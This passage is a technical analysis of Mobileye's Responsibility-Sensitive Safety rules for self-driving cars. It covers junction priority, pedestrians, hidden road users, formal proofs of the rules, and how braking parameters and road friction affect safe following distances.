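The rules so far prevent collisions if everyone obeys them. The fifth principle covers cases where another road user fails to make the proper response. If the ego vehicle can then avoid a collision without breaking a duty to anyone else, it must do so.

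To plan its escape, the ego vehicle predicts that the other car will keep its present acceleration or, if it is slowing down, keep slowing until it stops. A manoeuvre counts as an escape if, under that prediction, the two cars don't collide and are no longer in a dangerous situation at the end of the planned time. It is legal if its first command also complies with the ego vehicle's proper response to every other road user and the whole manoeuvre stays within the usual limits on acceleration, braking and steering.

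Two cars are travelling at 25 m/s in neighbouring lanes, with the front of the ego vehicle 4 metres ahead of the other car's rear bumper. The other car is 1 metre away and drifting towards the ego vehicle at a steady 0.5 m/s, so they will touch in two seconds. If the ego vehicle brakes slightly harder than 2 m/s², it will drop back more than 4 metres in that time, and the other car will pass in front of it. A car following the ego vehicle doesn't prevent this, because a front car may always brake at up to b_max. A car on the ego vehicle's other side may well rule out a swerve. After the near miss, the ego vehicle must still fall back to a safe following distance, because the definition requires it to get out of danger altogether.

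*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) gives the example of boxes falling off a lorry, which the car should avoid by changing lanes if it can do so without causing a new crash. When a car cuts in unsafely, Mobileye expects only moderate braking from the driver behind.

*A Deontic Logic Analysis*, which translates RSS into a formal logic of obligations, leaves out the fourth and fifth principles as too vague to formalise. The one-line principles are vague, but the definition of a legal escape is quite exact, though hard to apply in practice. A car must escape if a legal manoeuvre exists, but its software can test only some of the infinitely many possibilities, so failing to find one does not prove that none exists. There is also no proof that an escape will succeed, because the car's prediction of what other drivers will do may be wrong. For example, a driver who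 has drifted without looking may look up and swerve back.

### Junctions and the meaning of priority

Lane coordinates work poorly where roads meet. When a side road with a stop sign joins a main road, a car approaching on the side road is moving sideways at great speed in the main road's coordinates. Drivers on the main road would have to brake for every such car, although nearly all of them are about to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore let each car keep the coordinates of its own route and add priority, which determines which route has the right of way.

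Separate coordinates can place conflicting demands on a car where two routes overlap, because it might have to go straight ahead with respect to one neighbour and follow a bend with respect to another. RSS avoids this by defining the sideways response within each car's own route. The car moves back towards the position it held in that route when the danger began. Once both cars are on the same route and out of danger, the ordinary lane rules apply again.

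When routes cross, the sideways distance between vehicles is nearly always unsafe, so whether the situation is dangerous depends on the lengthwise distance. According to Mobileye, the lengthwise distance can be safe in three ways. If the situation later becomes dangerous, who has to respond depends on which of the three applied just before.

| Why the distance is safe | Proper response when it no longer is |
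|---|---|
| The car without priority can still stop before it enters the other route | The car without priority brakes to a stop; the other drives on |
| The car without priority is nearer the crossing, and the car with priority could stay behind it even if it braked at b_max | The car with priority brakes to a stop; the other drives on |
| The two cars cannot be at the crossing at the same time, however they accelerate and brake within the limits | The cars avoid each other by changing lanes or passing; if they can't, both brake |

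Suppose a car on the side road approaches at 8 m/s while a car on the main road is driving at 15 m/s, with the previous section's parameter values. The side-road car needs 11.7 metres to stop, so the distance is safe in the first way until it is that close to the main road. If it goes further without stopping, the distance may still be safe in the second way. The main-road car needs 35.0 metres to stop, and the side-road car would cover 4 metres braking at b_max, so the main-road car has to be at least 31.0 metres further from the crossing than the side-road car. The side-road car may therefore pull out if the main-road car is at least 42.7 metres from the crossing when the side-road car reaches its last stopping point. Otherwise, the side-road car has to stop.

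The third way covers cars that move too slowly to fit the other two, such as one that stops at a stop sign and then creeps forward. The software works out the earliest and latest times each car could reach the crossing, and the distance is safe if the two cars' time intervals don't overlap.

The second way lets cars join dense traffic, where a car on a side road might otherwise wait all day. But it can assign blame oddly. Suppose a self-driving car pulls out with 45 metres to spare and a distracted driver on the main road runs into it. Under RSS, only the distracted driver is responsible. Mobileye concedes that people would often put some of the blame on the car that didn't yield. It answers that RSS only has to avoid clearing a self-driving car that people would blame, and that a self-driving car on the main road won't insist on its priority. That answer works for a self-driving car on the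 main road, but here the self-driving car is the one that pulled out. RSS fails Mobileye's own standard of soundness in this case, because it clears the self-driving car of a crash for which many people would hold it partly responsible.

A traffic light changes which route has priority, but it doesn't cancel the second way. This is what "right of way is given, not taken" means in practice. Suppose a car has entered a junction legally and is stuck there in a queue when the light changes. The next car approaches on green at 15 m/s and needs 35.0 metres to stop. If it is further away than that, it must brake, and it is at fault if it hits the stuck car, as Shashua said of the car that drives into a blocked junction.

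The outcome is different if another driver runs a red light when the ego vehicle is only 20 metres from the crossing. The distance was safe in the first way, because the other driver could have stopped, so that driver has to respond. The ego vehicle still has to avoid the collision if it legally can. In Weast's account, it likewise yields once the other car clearly isn't going to stop.

RSS relies on signs, lights and maps to establish who has right of way. *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) objects that RSS doesn't explain what right of way is or when it passes from one driver to another. According to that paper, when no rule applies, most drivers leave the space to whoever can occupy it faster and more easily. *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) builds on RSS with a strategy for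 junctions without signals that lets one car through at a time, starting with the nearest. If four cars are equally near, none of them moves. The one-at-a-time limit is that paper's assumption, but RSS has no tie-breaker either. RSS can establish that moving off is acceptable, but the driving policy has to decide which car goes first.

The software also has to convert each real junction into routes with priorities. According to Intel's *Construction of the RSS Scenes between two vehicles*, the conversion supplied with its library doesn't cover all road layouts or every way two vehicles can meet, and one gap is a car driving backwards. A car that "uses RSS at junctions" may therefore do so only at the layouts that somebody has programmed.

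### Car parks and other places without lanes

A car park has no routes to measure along, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead use sets of possible trajectories, which they calculate from the way a car steers. A car drives in a circle if its steering angle and speed stay constant. The circle's radius is the car's speed divided by its yaw rate, the rate at which its heading changes. At 5 m/s and a yaw rate of 0.5 radians per second (about 29 degrees per second), the radius is 10 metres.

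The rule limits how fast the car may turn and how quickly it may tighten or widen its circle. Suppose these limits allow the car in the example to reach any radius between 7.7 and 14.3 metres by the end of a 0.3-second response time. If its yaw rate may not exceed 0.5 radians per second, its heading can also change by up to 8.6 degrees in either direction during that time. After the response time, the rule assumes that the car stays on whichever circle it has reached. The paths within these limits form a fan in front of the car. The software may use a somewhat larger fan to simplify the calculation, since this errs on the side of caution.

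Each car has one fan of possible paths for braking and another for continuing forward. The forward fan is longer because, after the response time, the car may do anything from braking at b_max to accelerating at a_max. The software tests whether two cars' fans allow a collision. If they don't allow one when both cars brake, the cars are far enough apart. In a dangerous situation, a car may drive on if the other can safely brake for it. Otherwise, it must brake and hold its curve.

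This response is designed to meet two requirements. Others must be able to work out where a car could end up in an emergency, and a car in danger from several vehicles at once must be able to make the same response to all of them. Swerving to a new course would meet neither requirement, so a driver who would naturally steer around a reversing car has to treat the steering as an escape, under the conditions described above.

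CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, has a sensor that applies these rules at junctions, in places without lanes, and to pedestrians. The simulator supplies the exact positions of everything nearby, so a trial there tests the rules without the errors of real cameras.

### Pedestrians

A pedestrian can have a route with a priority, like a car. On a zebra crossing the route is obvious, and a traffic light may determine the priority. In a residential street, where a pedestrian could go anywhere, the rule limits how fast people may turn and assumes that in an emergency they continue in a straight line after their response time. Pedestrians have priority in such a street, but cars have priority on a faster road with a pavement, where drivers need not expect somebody on the pavement to run into the road.

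Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give three examples, the first of which is a pedestrian standing in a residential street. The pedestrian could set off in any direction, so the rule covers straight paths in every direction. With a delay of half a second, and 2 m/s² for both acceleration and braking, a standing person could cover 50 centimetres before stopping. A car must therefore drive so that its proper response would keep it outside a circle of that radius around the pedestrian. To support the 2 m/s² figure, the paper cites the sprinter Usain Bolt's estimated acceleration of 3.09 m/s².

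In the second example, a pedestrian facing a red light is waiting at a zebra crossing while a car approaches on green. The car may assume the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, and may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car is far enough away to stop, the car must stop. If the pedestrian steps out later, the car is not responsible.

The third example is a pedestrian running through a residential street at 10 km/h, or about 2.7 m/s. The possible paths form a triangle in front of the runner. The paper says that the same parameters make this triangle roughly 15 metres long, and that a car should not enter the runner's route any closer than that. But the parameters actually give

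2.7 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + 3.7² / (2 × 2) = 1.35 + 0.25 + 3.42 = 5.0 metres.

With the unrounded speed, the result is 5.2 metres. The October 2018 version of the paper still gives 15 metres, and Mobileye repeats that figure. The runner would have to brake at only about 0.5 m/s² to need that much room.

The error affects whether a car breaks the rule. A car that crosses 8 metres in front of a running child breaks it if the required distance is 15 metres, but not if it is 5. If the car crosses beyond the required distance, the paper holds the pedestrian responsible for running into it. Many readers will prefer the larger distance, but then somebody has to choose parameters that produce it.

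That third example also gives pedestrians a duty to stop, which suits adults better than small children. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) reports that drivers in Germany may trust pedestrians to follow the rules only if the pedestrians are adults who show no clear sign of impaired judgment. A car that applies the pavement rule there would have to tell children from adults.

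### What the car cannot see

When a driver hits someone they could not see, people often say the driver should have been more careful. To quantify this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the exposure time as the first moment at which the autonomous car can see an object. The ordinary rules apply from then on. Before then, the car can only make assumptions about what might be there, and if it assumed the worst, it could not drive at all.

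An early version of the paper sets a maximum reasonable speed for hidden vehicles, which depends on the place. Its example is a car leaving a car park onto a narrow street with a limit of 30 km/h, where a building blocks the view to the left. The driver might assume that nobody is travelling faster than 60 km/h, twice the limit. With the parameter values from the previous section, a car at that speed needs 42.4 metres to stop, so the ego vehicle has to edge forward until it can see about that far. If it assumed that everyone kept to the limit, 12.6 metres would be enough. If someone arrives faster than the assumed speed and there is a crash, then under RSS, only that driver is responsible.

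The same reasoning limits lane changes on a motorway. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle changing lanes at 25 m/s needed a gap of 87.1 metres to a car approaching from behind at 30 m/s. If 30 m/s is the fastest speed it assumes, it has to see at least that far back before it moves over. If heavy rain cuts its view to 45 metres, it may change lanes only if it assumes that no car behind is going faster than 24 m/s. Few motorways justify that assumption, so the car should stay in its lane.

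The car in front can also hide an obstacle. At 30 m/s the safe following distance is 69.9 metres, but stopping for a stationary obstacle takes 126.1 metres. If the front car swerves at the last moment and reveals a broken-down lorry, the ego vehicle will hit the lorry unless it can swerve too. The following distance is enough only if the front car responds to the lorry in good time. The proof for hidden road users relies on a similar condition, that whoever blocks the view responds properly to the road users on both sides. Without that condition, two drivers can each make a reasonable assumption and still collide, with neither of them responsible.

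Children running out from between parked cars are the hardest case. Mobileye imagines a child who runs out at 10 km/h and whom the camera first detects when the car is 0.3 metres short of the child's path. A car at 1 m/s needs more than 0.4 metres to stop. Mobileye concludes that a car would have to drive at less than 1 m/s even if it passed 5 metres from the parked cars, which it calls "too defensive". This argument uses the mistaken 15 metres. With the correct figure of 5.2 metres, a car that kept slightly further away could drive faster. Most residential streets are too narrow for that, so the argument still holds there.

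The early version of the paper therefore proposed a weaker test, which Mobileye's document also uses. The car is not responsible for hitting a hidden pedestrian if it meets two conditions. First, it must not accelerate after the exposure time and must brake once the response time is over. Second, its average speed between the exposure time and the collision must be lower than the pedestrian's. According to the paper, a car meets the second condition if it can stop within a distance equal to its sideways distance from the hidden spot. With a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², the car can travel at up to 6.7 km/h at a sideways distance of 1 metre, 10.7 km/h at 2 metres and 19 km/h at 5 metres.

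These speeds are still very low. The test also, uncomfortably, makes it easier to clear the car of responsibility the faster the child runs. The RSS paper considers it common sense to blame the pedestrian if the car was moving much more slowly. That may be true for a sprinting adult, but the paper's initial example was a child chasing a ball.

Graubohm and colleagues find that the RSS documents seem to contradict themselves here. The documents call it over-defensive to slow down for people who might emerge from any hidden spot, which suggests that cars may pass parked vehicles at a fairly normal speed. Yet the test just described can require a car to drive below 10 km/h before anyone has appeared. A car that passes close to parked vehicles at ordinary speed is in effect assuming that nobody will step out from behind them, which human drivers also assume every day and are occasionally wrong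 about.

To find out how much caution would slow a car, Graubohm and colleagues built a model in which the car must be able to stop for a pedestrian who walks out from behind a parked vehicle at 1.6 m/s. They assumed a reaction time of one second and braking of 6.5 m/s², which are far from the worst conceivable values. When the car passed a large camper van at a distance of 1 metre on a 50 km/h road, the speed the model allowed fell below 1 m/s for a short stretch. In a second simulation, the car passed three such vans at a distance of 32.5 centimetres. The trip took 29.1 seconds, compared with 16.8 for a car that ignored the hidden areas. With icy roads, slow reactions and sprinting pedestrians, it took 76 seconds. Even the slow car in the first two runs could hit a running child, since children can run twice as fast as the 5 km/h that standard tests use.

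*Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) describes a planner that assumes hidden pedestrians move at no more than 0.84 m/s, about half the speed in Graubohm and colleagues' model. In a simulated test, the car had already slowed by 65 percent when it detected a pedestrian 6.5 metres away. The pedestrian walked at exactly this assumed maximum, so the test provides little evidence of how the car would respond to a child who runs.

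Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not choose such numbers alone, because each choice determines which pedestrians a whole fleet of cars cannot avoid hitting. They see two alternatives to slowing traffic drastically. Cities can rebuild streets so that nobody can step out from a hidden spot right beside the lane, or the public can agree openly that some of these crashes will continue.

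## What the proofs guarantee

A company that claims a proof of safety under RSS may mean any of three things:

- The following guarantee: a car that obeys the rules does not hit the car in front, as long as the front car stays within the limits RSS assumes for it.
- The no-collision theorem: if every road user obeys the rules, there are no collisions.
- The fault guarantee: if two road users who can see each other collide, at least one of them failed to make the proper response.

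The guarantees differ mainly in how much they require of other people. The guarantee for following another car, which comes from the single-lane proof, requires very little. The front car must not reverse or brake harder than b_max, but its driver may otherwise be drunk or distracted. The other premises are that the ego vehicle starts from a safe gap, begins to brake within the response time and brakes at b_min or harder, and that b_min is smaller than b_max. A manufacturer can ensure most of this itself, but the guarantee covers only crashes in which the ego vehicle hits the car in front.

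### Why nobody collides if everyone complies

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a world without accidents "utopia" and give two proofs that it is possible. The first covers roads where all lanes follow the same curve and everyone can see everyone else.

As in the single-lane proof, any two cars on such a road start out safe and cannot collide before the situation becomes dangerous. If it does become dangerous, either the lengthwise or the sideways distance was still safe until that moment, and the proper response protects that distance. If it was the sideways distance, both cars stop drifting before they touch, whatever they do lengthwise. If it was the lengthwise distance, the rear car brakes in time, or both cars do if they are driving towards each other.

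Either the danger then ends, or the cars stop getting closer in one of the two directions. They haven't collided in either case, so the argument can start again from the next safe moment. The proof involves only the two cars. Others on the road would matter only if responding to them conflicted with the proper response, and the pairwise checks prevent that.

This proof doesn't cover junctions, where routes follow different curves. The paper says only that readers can easily verify that the same argument works there. Anyone who relies on the theorem at a junction should ask for the written proof. The paper also gives no separate proof for car parks.

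The second proof shows that if everyone obeys the rule for hidden road users, they all behave as if they could see one another, so the first proof applies even when views are blocked. The proof is by induction on the distance between two road users. At 10 centimetres nothing can stand between them, so they see each other. If they are further apart and a third road user blocks the view, the one in the middle is closer to each of them than they are to each other, so by the induction it responds properly to both. RSS lets a driver ignore a hidden road user only if that road user's presence would mean that somebody had broken the rules. Here nobody has, so the two drivers must each respond as if they could see the other.

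The printed proof assumes that another road user is blocking the view. A building can also block it, but a building can't respond to other road users. That case depends on a different part of the rule, which forbids driving faster than others may reasonably assume there. If everyone obeys it, no hidden car is going so fast that others were entitled to ignore the possibility. The theorem therefore probably holds for buildings too, but the paper doesn't prove this.

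### A crash with no responsible party

The no-collision theorem implies that after any collision, someone must have broken a rule. The fault guarantee is stronger: at least one of the two who collided must have broken a rule. It follows from the first proof, which uses only the conduct of those two. The proof for blocked views also depends on the conduct of whoever is between them, so the fault guarantee does not extend to that case.

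Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 30 m/s, 70 metres behind a van at the same speed. With the parameter values used so far, the safe distance is 69.9 metres, so the ego vehicle is complying. The van hides a broken-down lorry. At the last moment the van swerves into the next lane, and the lorry comes into view 80 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. Another car alongside prevents the ego vehicle from swerving too.

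The ego vehicle holds its speed for the 0.3-second response time, which leaves 71 metres. If it brakes at the required 4 m/s², it hits the lorry at about 66 km/h. Even if it brakes at 6 m/s², the hardest it can on this road, it hits the lorry at 25 km/h.

The ego vehicle kept a safe distance from the van and was entitled to assume the van was responding properly to anything ahead of it. The lorry was stationary and had no duty to move. The van broke its duty to the lorry but didn't hit anything. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether the van can be blamed for an accident between two other vehicles. The no-collision theorem still holds because the van broke a rule, even though neither of the vehicles that collided did.

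The paper lets drivers assume that the car ahead is responding properly because the alternative seems too cautious. A driver who always allowed for a stopped vehicle just beyond the car in front would need 45 metres to brake from 30 m/s at 10 m/s², and motorway drivers often leave less. This argument is weaker with the values used here, because RSS already requires 69.9 metres. A car that could brake at 8 m/s² would stop within 65.3 metres, including response time, and miss the lorry, so the crash happens to cars that can't brake much harder than b_min.

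### From "not responsible" to "safe"

A car that complies with RSS can still be in a crash. Another vehicle may hit it from behind, or a pedestrian may step out too late for it to stop.

There is a serious case for treating a car that never causes accidents as safe, as RSS does. No car can be guaranteed to avoid every crash, as the example of the surrounded car showed, so a usable standard has to cover other people's conduct too. RSS sets duties that everyone could accept at the same time, and the no-collision theorem shows that accidents would end if everyone did. Under a badly chosen set of duties, two drivers could both comply and still collide. The fifth principle also requires a car to avert crashes that others are causing, where it can.

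In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) require two proofs about a set of driving rules: that anyone who follows the rules is never to blame under them, and that at least one party is to blame in every accident. The first proof isn't enough by itself, because if the rules prevented nothing, nobody would ever be to blame and every car would satisfy them. RSS meets both requirements when views are clear.

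But the no-collision theorem assumes that everyone complies, and on real roads many people don't. For this reason, Hasuo considers it unrealistic to expect zero accidents from RSS. The theorem also can't be used to calculate how many crashes would remain if a tenth or half of all vehicles complied.

RSS also does not distinguish between complying cars that crash at different rates. Suppose one self-driving car slows early and gently when somebody is tailgating it, while another on the same motorway brakes at b_max whenever it has a reason to slow down. Both comply, because a front car may always brake at up to b_max, and neither is at fault under RSS if the tailgater hits it. The car that brakes abruptly will be hit more often, and its passengers will reasonably call it less safe.

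RSS's meaning of "responsible" also differs from the ordinary one. Hasuo separates two requirements for a rule. The proper response must avoid a collision, which has been proved for a single lane. It must also respect the five principles, so that other drivers can rely on it. Hasuo argues for this second requirement only informally, because the principles are not mathematical statements. A proof can therefore show that a car met the conditions of RSS, but not that people would consider it blameless.

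The case against inferring safety from compliance is stronger. To call a complying car safe, we also need to know how often such cars crash among drivers who don't comply, and we can learn that only by observation. Mobileye in effect accepts this, since its own 2024 methodology includes a target for the failure rate.

### What the theorems assume

All three guarantees apply to a simplified model of traffic. *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP* (Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, 2023) lists five assumptions that the RSS paper leaves partly implicit: sensors are perfect, cars accelerate exactly as commanded, one kind of road user is never mistaken for another, all drivers follow the same strategy, and vehicles stay in their lanes. The table adds the other conditions from the proofs. Its figures use the earlier parameter values, with both cars at 30 m/s.

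| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle knows all positions and speeds exactly | It may treat an unsafe gap as safe. If it overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s, the distance it calculates is about 8 metres too short |
| It recognises what kind of road user it is dealing with | It may apply the wrong limits, such as a car's to a pedestrian |
| Sensing, computing and reacting together take no longer than ρ | It starts to brake too late. An extra 0.3 seconds calls for another 13.9 metres |
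| The tyres and brakes can deliver b_min | It needs more room to stop: 39 metres more if it manages only 3 m/s² instead of 4 |
| The car accelerates exactly as commanded | A downhill slope or a fault may push it beyond a_max or weaken its braking |
| b_min is smaller than b_max | The formula may give a distance of zero for cars that will collide while braking |
| The front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max | The following guarantee fails. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops 11 metres sooner, and the ego vehicle may hit it at up to 34 km/h |
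| The gap starts out safe and shrinks gradually | A car that cuts in can leave the ego vehicle without enough room to stop |
| Road users agree on the lanes, routes and priorities, and keep to them | Two drivers may each expect the other to give way |
| Everyone else responds properly | The no-collision theorem no longer applies. The following guarantee still holds if the front car keeps to its own limits, and so does the fault guarantee |
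| Whoever blocks the view responds properly to the road users on both sides | Two vehicles may collide with neither of them responsible |
| Hidden road users stay below the assumed speed | The ego vehicle may pull out in front of someone it cannot avoid. RSS then holds that person responsible |

### Checking the proofs by machine

The 2017 proofs are written in ordinary mathematical prose, and some are only sketches. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions, so it will not accept a remark that something is easy to verify in place of a proof. It cannot check whether the assumptions fit a real road.

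In 2018, Roohi and colleagues wrote out the rules for any finite number of cars on a straight road, precisely enough for a proof assistant. They also posed five problems but left the proofs to others. Two of the problems concern safety and two concern liveness, which roughly means that something desirable eventually happens. The fifth concerns what the rules achieve when some cars ignore them. The researchers examined nine tools built to verify such systems automatically and found that none could express the problems.

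Writing the rules out exposed several faults. In the version of RSS that Roohi and colleagues read, a rear car that had stopped during its proper response could never move forward again. A front car that had stopped could move off, but could never slow down afterwards. The RSS paper's current wording for cars travelling in the same direction ends the response once the gap is safe. Roohi and colleagues also found that the definition of the danger threshold time can fail to identify any moment, depending on whether danger begins exactly at a given instant or just after it.

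Their most practical finding is that RSS gives a car time to respond to danger but assumes that it detects the danger instantly. In the benchmark, a car's view of the world may be up to ρ seconds old, and the car may then take another ρ seconds to respond, but the formula allows for only one of these delays. At 30 m/s, a car delayed by the full 0.3 seconds both times would need 83.8 metres instead of 69.9. Developers can avoid the problem by choosing a ρ that covers all the time from the camera image to the moment the brakes take effect.

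#### The Isabelle proofs

Crisafulli and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle. In their model, time passes in intervals of any length below ρ. At the start of each interval, every car receives the exact state of all the others and chooses an acceleration, which it keeps until the interval ends. If the gap is safe, the car may choose anything from full braking to a_max. If not, it must brake at b_min or harder.

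The proof depends on finding a property that is true at the start and remains true after every interval. Here, that property is that the gap exceeds the difference between the two cars' braking distances, so the rear car could still stop in time if it braked at once. With both cars at 30 m/s, that difference is 56.25 metres, and the remaining 13.6 metres of the safe distance allow for the response time. The proof for two cars took about 700 lines, and extending it to any number of cars in a lane took about 100 more.

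Crisafulli and colleagues report that the theorem is true but that the 2017 proof of it is faulty. They say the proof infers that the cars cannot have collided during an interval if the front car is ahead at its beginning and end. The earlier example of a rear car with better brakes shows that this inference is wrong, because if the cars could pass through each other, the rear car would still end up well behind. But the criticism seems too harsh for the single-lane proof as printed, which also compares the two cars' speeds throughout. When b_min is smaller than b_max, this comparison rules out a collision during braking. The Isabelle model also keeps this condition, since it requires the rear car's braking rate to be between b_min and b_max.

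The work also produced a shorter safe distance. The standard formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at a_max throughout the response time, but the car's actual acceleration can be used instead. Crisafulli and colleagues proved that this is safe, provided the car doesn't accelerate harder before its next check. With their parameter values and a response time of one second, the distance at a steady 110 km/h falls from 90 metres to 69. For a computer that responds in 0.03 seconds, it falls only from 40 metres to 39.

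A separate proof covers a row of cars moving sideways. Unlike cars under the single-lane rule, these cars can reverse direction, and the proof required 64 separate cases. It covers only sideways positions, so it doesn't check the central step of the multi-lane theorem, where the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last.

#### The KeYmaera X proofs

Strauss and Mitsch used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. They modelled two cars in one lane, travelling either in the same direction or towards each other, and proved that the cars don't collide in either case. The same-direction proof relies on essentially the same property as the Isabelle proof, which is reassuring because the two models treat time quite differently. In the oncoming case, both cars must brake at b_min, so the theorem doesn't cover the gentler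 rate that RSS allows the car in its own lane.

They also proved that the safe distances are as short as they can be. If the cars start even slightly closer than the formula allows, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision. This is consistent with the shorter distance that Crisafulli and colleagues found, because the minimum applies to a car that may accelerate at a_max while it is reacting, and the shorter distance is for a car that gives up this freedom.

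Strauss and Mitsch then showed how to turn a proved model into a Python program that does only what the model allows, so that engineers can test parameter values in simulation. The proof of the translation treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact. Their model also leaves out tyre friction, which would make the equations of motion much harder to handle.

These proofs from 2023 settle the single-lane case under ideal conditions. They only partly meet the 2018 challenge, which asked for automatic tools, because people had to supply the main ideas. Neither project covers junctions, blocked views or faulty sensors. Strauss and Mitsch left sideways movement for later. Crisafulli and colleagues were already working on curved lanes and crossings, and named sensor noise as a possible next step.

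## Choosing the parameter values

The proofs hold for any parameter values that keep b_min below b_max, so they cannot show whether particular values suit real traffic. Suppose a developer assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than 5 m/s² and keeps the example values used so far for the ego vehicle: a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of at least 4 m/s². With both cars at 30 m/s, the safe distance is then 36 metres, and the proof still holds. But many cars can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road. If the front car does so, and the ego vehicle holds its speed for 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the front car at about 55 km/h.

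More cautious values fail less often, but they make the car less useful. Weast gives the example of a developer who wants to rule out every rear-end crash. The ego vehicle would have to assume that every car ahead can brake as hard as a race car, and always keep the following distance this requires. Weast describes the parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

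### How much each value matters

The table changes one value at a time, with both cars at 30 m/s. The last column shows how many cars per hour could pass along one lane if each were 5 metres long and kept exactly the safe distance. With the learner's two-second gap, the figure would be about 1,660.

| Change to the example values | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 m | 1,440 |
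| Ego vehicle does not accelerate while reacting | 65.3 m | 1,540 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 81.1 m | 1,250 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 126.1 m | 820 |
| Response time of 1 second instead of 0.3 | 102.8 m | 1,000 |
| Ego vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 108.9 m | 950 |
| Ego vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 4 | 46.5 m | 2,100 |

A small change in the ego vehicle's own braking, b_min, has the largest effect on the safe distance. Raising b_min from 4 to 5 m/s² cuts the distance by a third. But b_min is also the braking that the ego vehicle must deliver whenever the gap becomes unsafe, so raising it makes stops harsher.

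The assumed acceleration matters mainly when the response is slow, which Crisafulli and colleagues also showed when they proved that a shorter distance was safe. A developer can achieve that reduction in distance by programming the car not to accelerate when the gap is close to the limit.

Three of the four values describe the ego vehicle, so its manufacturer can measure them or build the car to meet them. The fourth, b_max, describes other people's cars. The most cautious assumption, that the car in front could stop instantly as if it had hit a wall, adds 56 metres to the required following distance.

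### Why fixed values do not suit every road

Hasuo distinguishes quantities that change from moment to moment, such as speeds and positions, from parameters that stay the same throughout a scenario, such as braking rates. On a real road, though, braking rates depend on the tyres, the surface, the slope and the bend, and Koopman and colleagues examined how this affects the safe distance.

Friction sets the first limit. On a flat road, a car's maximum deceleration is the coefficient of friction between its tyres and the road multiplied by the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². To brake at 4 m/s², it needs a coefficient of at least 0.41. The coefficient is far higher than that on dry tarmac and far lower on ice. The front car may be able to brake harder than 9.8 m/s², because some tyre materials have a coefficient above 1. A proof that relies on an upper limit for the front car's braking therefore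 has to include an assumption about which tyres people fit.

A downhill slope reduces braking in two ways. The car presses less firmly on the road, which reduces friction, and gravity pulls it forward. If the slope makes an angle θ with the horizontal and the coefficient of friction is μ, the greatest possible braking is

b = 9.8 × (μ cos θ − sin θ).

On a downhill slope of 1 metre in 10, tyres that allow braking of at most 4 m/s² on level ground allow only 3 m/s². If the front car is still on level ground and can brake at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle needs a gap of 109 metres instead of 70. If both cars are on the slope, the front car's braking falls to about 7 m/s² and the ego vehicle needs 101 metres. If the coefficient of friction is below 0.1, the brakes cannot stop the car on this slope.

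Bends use up friction too, because the tyres have to push the car sideways to keep it on the curve. A car at 30 m/s in a bend with a radius of 225 metres needs a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². If a wet road allows 5 m/s² in total, only 3 m/s² is left for braking, because braking and sideways acceleration combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. More braking becomes available as the car slows. Banking can increase or reduce the braking available, depending on which way the road tilts.

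Braking performance varies. The ego vehicle's brakes may fade when they overheat, grip less after a splash from a puddle, or wear out, and cold or worn tyres have similar effects. The front car may brake harder than expected because its owner has fitted better brakes or tyres, or because a driver with strong legs presses the pedal harder. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 9.8 m/s², but doubt that this is true of every vehicle on public roads. Regulators could require cars to limit their braking, but those cars would then take longer to stop for a tree or a wall.

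#### When only one car is on ice

On ice, the safe distance depends heavily on the difference in how hard the two cars can brake. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the ego vehicle can brake at only 1 m/s². If the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 421 metres. If ice also limits the front car to 1.2 m/s², the safe distance is 102 metres.

Two cars on the same stretch of road can have different grip. Koopman and colleagues give an example from a snowy road, where the front car brakes hard in a cleared tyre track while the car behind is slightly to one side of the track, with its tyres on ice. An average grip value for the road would be wrong for both cars. A weather service's report of conditions over a kilometre has the same weakness, because stopping distance depends on the surface under each tyre during the few seconds of the stop.

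Conditions can also change after braking has begun. Suppose the ego vehicle is 69.9 metres behind the front car, as in the original example, and both are travelling at 30 m/s. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² on dry road. The ego vehicle reacts in time and brakes at 4 m/s² for two seconds, then runs onto a strip of ice that the front car's tyres missed. It can then brake at only 1 m/s², and it hits the stationary front car at about 68 km/h. The gap was safe under the parameter values that applied when the danger began, and both drivers responded properly for as long as they could.

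In some situations, no following distance is safe. Koopman and colleagues describe a steep valley with ice near the bottom. The front car slides down one side and up the other, then slides back towards the ego vehicle, which is sliding down behind it. RSS's rule for cars driving towards each other covers this geometry but can't prevent a collision when the cars have no grip.

Values that allow for nearly every condition would require following distances that drivers would hardly tolerate, such as a kilometre on a warm summer day in case of an icy hill. Another option is to treat friction and braking as probabilities and calculate a distance that suffices in, say, 99.9 percent of cases. Koopman and colleagues reject this because it gives up much of the benefit of a proof. They also object to calling the 99.9 percent value a "worst case" and carrying on as before, since this only hides the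 remaining risk.

### Small domains with their own proofs

Koopman and colleagues propose instead to divide a vehicle's operational design domain into many micro operational design domains. Developers already define the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive itself. One micro domain might cover flat, dry, divided motorways at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another might cover every icy hill. Each sets bounds on the braking rates and other parameters, and the car keeps enough distance for the worst case within those bounds.

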